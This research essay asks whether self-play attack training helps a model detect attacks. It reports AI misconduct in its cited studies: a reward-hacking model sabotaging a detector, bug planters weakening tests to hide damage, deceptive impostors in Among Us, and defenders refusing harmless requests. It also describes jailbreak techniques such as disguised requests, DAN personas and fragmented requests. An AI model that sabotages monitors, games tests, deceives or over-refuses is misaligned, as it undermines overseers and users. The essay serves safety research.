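Software bugs suit this kind of training because a computer can check them. A planted bug is real if it makes a previously passing test fail, and a repair works if the test passes again.

Earlier systems separated creating bugs from repairing them. BugLab, built in 2021 by Miltiadis Allamanis and colleagues at Microsoft Research, trains one model to choose small edits that break correct code and another to find and fix the resulting bugs. SelfAPR, from 2023, makes its training bugs by altering earlier versions of the program it will repair. SWE-smith and BugPilot use language models to produce bugs in bulk, but their methods don't change as the repairing model improves.

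*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes training a single 32-billion-parameter model to both plant and repair bugs. As the planter, the model receives a software project, works out how to run its tests and then breaks something, usually by deleting a chunk of code or undoing an old improvement. It also removes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage. Automatic checks accept the bug only if it makes passing tests fail and every file the planter changed contributes to the failure. As the repairer, the same model receives the broken project and the tests the planter removed, and has to make those tests pass. The code left by a failed repair can become a new bug.

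The repairer earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The planter's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts (usually eight) that succeed:

r = −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A bug that the repairer fixes in a quarter of its attempts gives the planter a reward of 0.55, and one that it fixes in half of them gives only 0.1. Bugs that are almost impossible to fix are a poor choice for the planter, because eight attempts measure difficulty only roughly. If the repairer has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, all eight attempts will fail about two-thirds of the time, and the planter's reward will then be −0.8. The planter's average reward is highest for bugs that the repairer fixes around 20% to 25% of the time.

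After this training, the model's solve rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 harder ones. Evaluation noise on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. The model also stayed ahead of a version trained on issues and tests written by people, even though the benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language and the self-play training included no such descriptions.

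### Training in one role at a time

To find out what each role contributed, Wei and colleagues also trained the model only to plant bugs or only to repair them. The model that only planted bugs got worse at repairing them. The model that only repaired bugs did worse than the one trained to do both.

The planting-only result is evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that someone who makes attacks will get better at dealing with them as a side effect. It isn't conclusive, because long training on any other task can weaken a skill the model isn't using, and this training rewarded the model for breaking code. But if planting bugs had taught the model much about fixing them, the result should have shown some sign of it.

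The repair-only result is more interesting because the comparison is close to a yoked control. The repair-only model learned from bugs planted in earlier self-play runs, without planting any itself. But the gap between the two models doesn't measure only the benefit of planting, because they didn't train on identical bugs in the same order. The researchers had saved the repair-only model's bugs beforehand and filtered them, whereas the model trained in both roles faced new bugs that changed as it learned.

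Wei and colleagues attribute the repair-only model's weaker results mainly to the lack of an evolving supply of bugs. They also think that planting bugs in itself teaches the model, because it has to find out which tests pass, break the code in a meaningful way and hide the damage. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the planter's reward with a simpler one that checked only that the bug was valid, not how hard it was to fix. The repairer ended up almost as good. So teaching the planter to aim at the repairer's weak spots hardly mattered, although the detectors of hallucinations and reasoning errors described earlier did worse when their opponents became too easy. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single number from eight attempts is too noisy for the planter to learn much from.

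The planter's method of creating bugs mattered more. When the planter was told only to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the repairer learned least. The repairer learned more when the planter deleted large pieces of code, and most when deletions were mixed with reversals of past changes to the code.

Repairing a bug is also different from detecting one. The repairer has the tests that define correct behaviour and works only on code known to be broken, so it can't raise a false alarm. A reviewer checking for sabotage must first decide whether anything is wrong, and these results don't show whether planting bugs would help with that.

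### When planted bugs teach little

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried their own version of Meta's method on a 30-billion-parameter model with only 101 starting issues. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, but the standard deviation between evaluation runs was about 1.3 points, so the gain may not be real.

Liang and colleagues found a likely reason when they looked at 63 planted bugs that the model had tried to repair four times each. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3. The model could learn nothing from these 50 bugs, 79.4% of the total, because none of them gave it both successful and failed attempts to compare. In Liang and colleagues' own system, a stronger model demonstrates how to fix some of the bugs that the learner can't, and the score reached 31.7%. The planter and repairer in that system start from the same base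 model but train separately, so useful bug-planting doesn't require shared weights.

Bugs can also be valid without being realistic. Because training data for code repair is scarce, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had a single model alternate between making bugs and fixing them. They point out that unit tests can certify that a repair is correct, but not that the bug resembles one a programmer would make. They therefore guide the model's bug-making with reference examples and keep some of those examples in the training. People who forge attacks for practice face a similar problem, since they can become experts in their own style of forgery.

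Wei and colleagues describe a more extreme failure that could happen in theory. The planter could add code that fails at random, scramble the project so that nobody can find that code, and set the failure rate to whatever earns the most reward. The repairer would then have no way to improve. In a less extreme case, the planter might keep making one kind of bug harder, which would keep its reward high but teach the repairer little else. Wei and colleagues recommend having the planter work with a wide range of real code and stopping training well before it reaches its best strategy.

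### Writing harmful prompts and answering them

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which trains one model both to write prompts and to respond to them. This method is closer to detection, because the defender has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The attacker rewrites a plain request. If the request is harmful, it makes the intent harder to see, and if it is harmless, it makes the request look suspicious. The defender then answers. Both roles reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

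The main rewards are zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker can therefore win by provoking either a harmful answer or a needless refusal, so a defender that refuses everything will do badly.

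Two smaller rewards fall outside the zero-sum contest. Both sides earn points for following the required format, and the attacker earns points if its version of a harmful request is still harmful and its version of a harmless one is still harmless. The researchers also adjusted the rewards for the two roles separately before each update, which they found critical for training a single model on opposite goals.

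In most of the main tests, the model also trained on helpful answers it had generated itself. Without this extra fine-tuning, self-play made it much worse at ordinary conversation.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that if the contest reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They model the contest as follows, where x is the attacker's prompt, y is the defender's response and r is the judge's score:

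min over attackers, max over defenders: E[r(x, y)]

An unsafe response scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gave an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score to −1, so the equilibrium score can't be higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that it was at equilibrium.

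The proof is short because it assumes a lot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the judge rates a response as safe. The proof further assumes that a defender that refuses every request never scores below 0. The actual training violates this assumption by design, because the defender loses points for refusing harmless requests.

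Liu and colleagues respond that the theorem still holds if the ban on needless refusals is treated as a limit on which defenders are permitted. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the ban would exclude. To repair the argument, one would have to assume that some permitted defender refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, but the ability to tell the two apart is what the training is supposed to produce.

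La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and Fragments* that if the contest rewards only safety, a defender can play optimally by refusing every request, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the defender is useful. They suggest looking for the most helpful defender among those that never fail.

In the theorem, the attacker and defender are two separate players, and the result would hold even if they shared no weights. It is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that generating attacks makes a model better at detecting them.

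### Better discrimination or more refusals

The most useful comparison in the Self-RedTeam experiments is between self-play and training only to defend. The table shows both for five models, all with the extra fine-tuning. Each cell lists the defence-only figure first, then the self-play figure.

WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some disguised. Its figures here are for the disguised ones. DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts tell a model to adopt a persona with no rules. The last column gives d′ for WildJailbreak, calculated from the two rates by counting a safe response to a harmful prompt as a hit and a refusal of a harmless prompt as a false alarm.

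| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% → 53.9% | 32.8% → 33.0% | 98.5% → 96.6% | 1.77 → 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% → 48.9% | 21.4% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 2.24 → 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% → 37.2% | 10.4% → 10.6% | 98.8% → 96.9% | 2.24 → 2.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 21.4% | 23.0% → 23.9% | 94.1% → 93.6% | 2.21 → 2.31 |
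| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 43.2% → 24.0% | 45.2% → 39.6% | 89.4% → 80.6% | 1.42 → 1.57 |

On WildJailbreak, self-play and defence-only training led to about the same discrimination on average. Discrimination was slightly lower with self-play for the three Qwen models and slightly higher for the two Llama models. Attack success rates were clearly lower with self-play (for Qwen2.5-14B, 37.2% compared with 50.5% for defence-only training), but every model trained by self-play also refused more harmless prompts, which offset the gain.

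Bad News players showed the same pattern, in which a lower score for the attacks comes mostly from greater suspicion. With self-play, Qwen2.5-14B resisted 13 more of every 100 attacks and refused 2 more of every 100 harmless prompts, a trade-off many developers would accept. But these results give little reason to think that practice at attacking made the model better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. The d′ values are also somewhat uncertain, because when a model refuses only 1% or 2% of harmless prompts, a handful of different answers can change d′ noticeably.

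Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play had the higher d′ for all five models, by 0.06 to 0.26. For Qwen2.5-14B, it also cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 12.2% to 4.0%. So self-play may produce a small gain in discrimination that the fine-tuning hides or cancels out.

Self-RedTeam reduced answers to harmless requests most in the Llama model whose safety training had been removed. The model answered 99.2% of the disguised harmless prompts before the training and 80.6% afterwards. It became more inclined to refuse, but it also got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The original model gave harmful answers to 99.1% of the disguised harmful prompts, so it barely distinguished between the two kinds (d′ = 0.04). Self-play raised its d′ to 1.57, but defence-only training raised it to 1.42, so most of that gain did not require practice at attacking.

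A low attack success rate can be misleading. After an ordinary Llama model trained by self-play without private reasoning, only 2.4% of disguised attacks succeeded against it, the lowest rate for any version of that model on WildJailbreak, but it answered just 52.8% of the harmless prompts.

### Fresher attacks as the explanation

Even where self-play did better, the cause may have been training on disguised requests rather than learning to write them. The defence-only model seems to have trained only on plain requests, while in self-play the attacker rewrote half of the requests to disguise them. The WildJailbreak test also used disguised requests, so a model that had read such requests from any source might have done better on it.

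Self-play also gave the model about 50% more training examples and took 44% to 48% longer when neither version had the extra fine-tuning. Its attacks changed as the defender improved, so they were more varied and better matched to the defender's weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

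The results for DAN prompts fit this explanation. These prompts use a persona rather than rewriting the request. With the extra fine-tuning, self-play had no advantage on them for four of the five models. If writing attacks gave a model a general understanding of manipulation, one would expect it to help against DAN prompts too.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models against attackers that adapt to their target. Against PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, attack success on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, it fell only from 76% to 66%. Both comparisons are with the original model, so they show that the full training method helps but not which parts of it are responsible.

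Meta's bug-planting experiment has the same confound. Its repair-only model trained on a saved collection of bugs, while the model trained in both roles kept getting new ones. Neither team ran the control needed to separate the two explanations, in which a defender makes no attacks but learns from a separate attacker that keeps improving. Liu and colleagues used a single model partly to save memory and partly because they hoped it would find and correct its own blind spots.

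*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) describes an experiment in which a frozen attacker kept writing new tasks throughout the defender's training. The defender did better on every reported measure when the attacker learned as well, so new tasks alone did not provide the full benefit. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers that learn produce more robust defenders than frozen ones.

### Shared weights against separate models

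Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, did run the missing control. Their system, Safety Self-Play, has one model write jailbreaks for 5,000 harmful goals and respond to them. A judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the rewards for the two roles always add up to 1:

attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

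The system also stores cases where either role did badly and returns to them later. For the control, the researchers replaced the shared model with two models that learned alongside each other. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six kinds of jailbreak tested.

| Model | No defence | Two separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
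| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Mistral 8B | 74.9% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

The shared model did better in all 24 combinations of model and attack type. This is the best evidence so far that a model benefits from making attacks itself. For Qwen, training against a separate attacker lowered the attack success rate by 71.5 percentage points, and sharing the weights lowered it by another 4.2. If both figures are right, nearly all of the benefit comes from exposure and feedback.

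The shared model's lower attack success rate could also come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Wang and colleagues trained only on harmful goals, so the defender could earn the full reward by refusing everything. On a test of over-refusal, the shared version of Qwen refused 25.3% of safe prompts, compared with 29.6% to 36.2% for the other defences they tested, but they give no figure for the two-model version. By a rough calculation, if the two-model version refused only about 12% of safe prompts, it would be just as good as the shared version at telling harmful prompts from safe ones, and the whole difference in attack success would come from the shared version's greater readiness to refuse.

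There are other reasons for caution. The results have no margins of error, and one of the shared model's figures for Vicuna is 5.1% in one table and 10.1% in another (the average above uses the higher one). The shared model also gets more training than a separate defender, because both roles update its weights, and the two defenders train on different attacks, because the separate defender faces a separate attacker. A stricter test would compare the shared model with a yoked copy, which only defends but trains on every attack the shared model makes.

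Other researchers have found that separating the roles works better. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base model. On Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, they report that this produced consistently safer models than self-play with shared weights, with no loss of reasoning ability. Their comparison has its own confound. Training a small adapter changes a model much less than retraining all of its weights, so the improvement could come from protecting what the base model already knew rather than from separating the roles.

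Several other systems get good results without sharing the trained weights, though the studies don't isolate the effect of sharing. In *Safety Alignment of LMs*, Paulus and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker and defender together, and the defender became both more helpful and harder to attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes separate adapters trained in turns. Defence was weaker when the attacker started as an untrained base model than when it had already practised on single messages. The defender's helpfulness stayed high either way, which suggests that a more skilled opponent improved its safety without making it refuse more.

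In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues trained one model with separate adapters for attacking and defending, where the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. The model improved in both roles, and the defender also resisted attacks with goals it hadn't trained on. A defender that sees only the latest message can't reliably stop such attacks while staying helpful, because an innocent user might send the same message. Practice at writing attacks wouldn't solve that problem, since the defender still wouldn't see the earlier conversation.

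The two direct comparisons of shared and separate weights disagree, and each also changes something besides weight sharing. Wang and colleagues' control is closer to the right one because both versions learn from an evolving attacker. But without refusal rates for both versions, their comparison can't show that shared weights improved discrimination.

### How each role affects the other

Liu and colleagues found a sign during training that a model's role as defender affected how it played the attacker, which is the reverse of the effect the claim predicts. When Llama 3.1 played the attacker, it refused to write 25.3% of the prompts it was asked for, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. The researchers think Llama's caution as a defender carried over to its work as an attacker.

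The Llama model without safety training refused 7.2% of the time as an attacker. Before self-play, it had given harmful answers to nearly all disguised attacks, so at least some of these refusals probably came from its practice at defending. Skill or caution can therefore pass between roles that share weights, which makes it more plausible that practice at attacking could affect defence. It doesn't show that the effect would be helpful.

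## Whether making and recognising harmful content share machinery in a model

When the same model writes and detects attacks, practice at writing them can improve detection only if the two skills depend on some of the same weights. If a model uses different weights to write phishing emails and to recognise them, training it to write them will leave its ability to recognise them about the same. Researchers can test for shared weights by damaging one skill and checking whether the other gets worse too.

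### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. For each model, they disabled its refusals, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and gave every weight w a score:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly minus the score, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that the model needs to produce the answer. The researchers averaged the scores over all the answers and picked the weights with the most negative averages. From these, they excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, such as following harmless instructions, and pruned the others, which means setting them to zero.

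They pruned only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. They then tried to get harmful answers by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a compliant answer and having the model continue. Pruning reduced the harmfulness of Llama's answers from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most other jailbreaks also became much less effective. The main exception was a prompt containing 256 invented examples of compliance, for which the average harmfulness of Llama's answers fell only from 0.43 to 0.24.

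When their refusals were also disabled, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so pruning had done more than make them refuse more often. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size changed almost nothing.

The researchers also identified the weights separately for each kind of harm. For instance, they used requests for malware, leaving out any that also involved privacy violations, and then tested the pruned model on privacy violations. For almost every pair of harms they tried, removing the weights for one substantially reduced the other. The weights for different harms overlapped a good deal with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions. So a model seems to write malware and hate speech partly with the same small set of weights.

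This separation appears to come from safety training. When the loss on a trivia test was limited to five points, pruning could cut harmful answers by 92% in the safety-trained Llama but by only 48% in the version without that training. The separation was also clearer in larger models. Since training seems to affect the separation, a model that practises attack and defence together might be organised differently from the ones in this study.

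### What the pruned models could still recognise

The recognition results bear most on the claim. The researchers gave the models harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and asked whether each was harmful. Another model graded the models' explanations of why a request was harmful. The table shows the figures before and after pruning.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
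| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Both models lost nearly all of their ability to write harmful answers and kept most of their ability to recognise harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are separable, which seems right, but their description of the other abilities as "largely intact" is a little too strong. Average accuracy across harmful and harmless requests fell from 98.5% to 84% for Llama and from 99.5% to 89% for Qwen.

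Qwen caught fewer harmful requests and raised more false alarms, so it got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama's result is less clear because it already caught nearly all harmful requests before pruning. A greater tendency to label requests harmful could explain its extra false alarms by itself only if the pruned model caught about 99.99% of harmful requests. The dataset has 512 harmful requests, which is too few to rule that out.

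These figures also depend on prefilling, in which the researchers started the model's reply with a neutral phrase so that it had to give a verdict. Without prefilling, the pruned Qwen refused 91% of the time to say whether a request was harmful, and both models refused almost every request for an explanation. A developer would need a way around these refusals to use such a model as a monitor. The test was also fairly easy because most of the harmful requests were blatant, such as one for a script to hack into a government database. Disguised requests might have revealed a larger loss.

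Another experiment had the opposite effect, leaving Qwen able to write harmful content but barely able to recognise it. After the researchers removed a much larger set of weights that Qwen used for refusing, it readily wrote harmful answers (0.64), but called only 18% of harmful requests harmful, compared with 12% of harmless ones. It explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. When the researchers removed refusals with a gentler method, Qwen identified 63% of harmful requests with no false alarms.

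The sets of weights that mattered most for writing, refusing, explaining and detecting overlapped very little. For any two of these abilities, the weights in both sets made up less than 3.3% of the weights in either. This counts against the idea that attacking and detecting are the same skill.

The pruning result doesn't rule out a benefit from practice. Pruning identifies weights that a trained model needs, but further training can change any of its weights. Writing and recognising harmful content may also draw on the same knowledge. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of their ability to write harmful answers, so they had evidently kept much of what they knew about the subject. If practice at attacking taught a model something new, such as an unfamiliar way to disguise a request, its detection could improve. But a model could probably learn the same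 thing by reading attacks that another model wrote.

### Grover and later detectors

An older result seems to point the other way. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that wrote convincing news articles from a headline, and reported that Grover was also the best detector of those articles. Given 5,000 labelled articles of its own and 5,000 by people, it could tell the two apart 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detectors.

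Part of that gap comes from size, because the most accurate Grover detector had 1.5 billion parameters and the other detectors had at most 355 million. The table shows accuracy against Grover generators of different sizes, with the detectors' sizes in brackets.

| Detector | Largest generator (1.5 billion) | Middle (355 million) | Smallest (124 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (1.5 billion) | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
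| Grover (355 million) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT (340 million) | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |

At similar sizes, Grover still led the better rival by a substantial 5 to 12 points. Zellers and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. To keep its articles coherent, Grover picked each word only from the most probable candidates, whereas people occasionally use unlikely words. Another Grover model rates nearly the same words as unlikely, so it is well placed to detect that they are missing.

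Grover was therefore recognising statistical patterns of machine-written text, which have nothing to do with deception. Its labels were "human" and "machine", so a perfect detector would flag an accurate article written by a machine and pass a dishonest one written by a person. Grover learned to write by predicting the next word of real articles, not by practising fake news, and it learned to detect from labelled examples, which provided exposure and feedback. When the researchers supplied only a few examples from the generator, accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing.

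Later work found that a good writer could be a poor detector of other models' text. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used a method that needs no labelled examples. It compares how probable a model finds a text x with how probable it finds slightly altered copies x′:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

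Machine-written text tends to score higher, because a model picks words with high probability and most changes make the text less probable. In one study, researchers tested 23 models as detectors of text from 15 others. On text from ChatGPT, a model with 125 million parameters had an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. A model of the same family with 6.7 billion parameters scored 0.58, and GPT-J, another large model, scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models seem to treat a narrower range of machine text as typical, so they miss text from models unlike themselves.

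Grover's advantage persisted in these experiments. On average, the best small detector was 0.07 behind what models achieved on their own text. But the advantage covers only text from the model itself and, to a lesser extent, from closely related models. *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that detectors trained on a medium-sized model's text also worked on text from its larger version, but that none worked on every generator. The advantage would matter most when a monitor checks a copy of itself.

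### Models that made what they could not judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) gave a more general reason to doubt that making something well implies judging it well. People usually find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, but the paper hypothesised that AI models can be better at producing content than at understanding it.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two versions of the same tasks, one asking for an answer and the other for a choice between answers. Paid online workers did the choosing version but wrote no answers. To get a human score for writing, the researchers had the workers mark answers that people had already written for the datasets as correct or incorrect. On 10 of the 13 language datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than them at choosing. The gap widened when the choices were harder. GPT-4 picked the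 right summary of an article every time when the wrong summaries were obviously wrong, but 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. It also failed simple questions about its own writing. After writing a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

The models tested date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. The experiments also compare models with people, and a model could be worse than people at choosing answers and still have learned something about choosing from its practice at writing them. The image experiments are even less relevant, because one model made the pictures and different ones judged them. The results are still a reason for caution about choosing a model as a monitor because it generates good attacks, since GPT-4 did worst on subtly wrong answers,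 which are the kind a saboteur would produce.

### Deceiving and detecting in games

Games of deception allow a closer comparison, because the same model can lie in one game and try to detect lies in the next. In Among Us, most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a spaceship, and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. Players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games and rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above the opposition should win ten games out of eleven.

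Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning were much better impostors than the others, but no better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that advances in frontier models were improving deception more than detection. *WOLF* (2025) summarises similar results from earlier games such as Hoodwinked and The Traitors, in which models lied convincingly but were poor at catching liars.

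These ratings are based on who won, and an impostor can win without fooling anyone, for example by killing quickly or running down the clock. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured detection and deception separately from winning by asking models during the meetings whom they suspected. Over more than 8,700 games, the 21 models' crewmate ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detection (r = 0.81), but their impostor ratings correlated only weakly with their skill at deception (r = 0.22). Among the open models, larger ones were better at detection but no better at deception, the reverse of the earlier conclusion. This is the better evidence because Mirakhor measured deception directly.

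Mirakhor also found that models that were better at detection survived less well as impostors (r = −0.62), whereas in people, better liars tended to be better lie detectors. This difference may be due to the setup of the games, in which each model played against copies of itself. An impostor whose model is good at detection faces opponents that are equally good at it, so it would be caught more often even if its lies were just as good as those of other models.

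Being similar to the liar did not obviously help a model detect lies, either. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia from transcripts of the party game Mafia. It did worse on 35 games played by the closely related GPT-4o than on 28 played by people. If models could spot a related model's lies as Grover spotted its own prose, we would expect GPT-4 Turbo to do better on GPT-4o's games, although the two sets of games may have differed in other ways. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that five models judging games of Werewolf in Chinese were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time. They caution that the wolves' language may reflect their role and what they know, since nobody checked which statements were lies.

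Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked inside Llama 3.3 70B for features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can label by topic. A feature labelled as acts of deception and dishonesty was more active in impostors than in crewmates, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.851, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Another, labelled as contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness, was more active in crewmates (0.182). The researchers suggest that this second feature may respond to analysing deception rather than carrying it out. That would fit the pruning results, but it is a guess based on one feature with an automatically generated label.

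None of these models had practised the game, so the results compare skills they already had. Like the studies of good liars, these results can't show whether training a model to deceive would make it better at detection.

### What else the training changes

Practice at attacking might make a monitor behave worse in other areas, even if it improved detection. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to slip insecure code into its answers made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. After training on 6,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions about a fifth of the time. This spread from a narrow kind of bad output to general bad behaviour is now called emergent misalignment. Training a code monitor by having it plant bugs could carry the same risk, because the exercise is nearly the same.

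The stated purpose of the code seems to matter a lot. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. A developer might therefore reduce the risk by presenting the attacks as authorised tests.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) found a similar spread. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. A model that learned to do this on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to work on code for a reward-hacking detector, it tried to sabotage the detector 12% of the time. This is worse than a loss of skill because a misaligned monitor could recognise attacks well and deliberately not report them. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable,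 a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the spread, although the model still hacked.

The damage can be avoided. The models that wrote and answered harmful prompts in self-play became harder to attack, probably because the same training rewarded them for defending. But those experiments mostly measured how the models responded to harmful prompts, so they could have missed problems such as quiet sabotage.

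Orgad and colleagues also found a possible way to limit the spread of misbehaviour. They trained models to give bad medical, financial or sports advice and used the results to find weights that contributed to misbehaviour on other subjects. They then removed those weights from the original model and repeated the training. The pruned model still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect, so harmful answers and the spread of misbehaviour seem to have different causes inside the model.

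### Whether an attacker remains a reliable judge

In Meta's bug-planting experiment, a model trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairing them, but the experiment did not measure its judgement. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) came closer to testing judgement directly in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained six copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each on a different kind of harmful output, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Each copy then rated all the copies' answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). All six rated harmless answers higher and harmful answers lower than a separate judge, GPT-4o mini, did. The copy trained on financial advice typically gave a 3 to answers that GPT-4o mini had given a 1.

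This looks like damaged judgement, and Weckauff and colleagues think a model that has come to see harmful advice as normal might rate this way. But they warn that the pattern could be regression to the mean. A rater can only be wrong about a 1 by going too high and about a 5 by going too low, so any noisy rater would produce it. They report no ratings from the original Qwen, which might have made the same mistakes. Ratings squeezed towards the middle can also leave the order of the answers intact. If so, a developer could correct the problem by moving the threshold for raising an alarm. Comparing the area under the ROC curve before and after the harmful training would show whether the models had become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

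Asking a model whether its training has changed it is unreliable. The copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always answered that they were more like a well-behaved AI system than a harmful one. Yet when the researchers collected ten answers to each question, these copies gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

Grover's advantage should be greatest when a monitor checks a copy of itself, but the monitor may also judge the copy's work too leniently because it is familiar. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more, and training them to recognise it strengthened the preference. Grover learned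 from thousands of labelled examples that its own style indicated machine-written text. A monitor without that feedback might mistake a bug planted by its copy for good code because the style is familiar.
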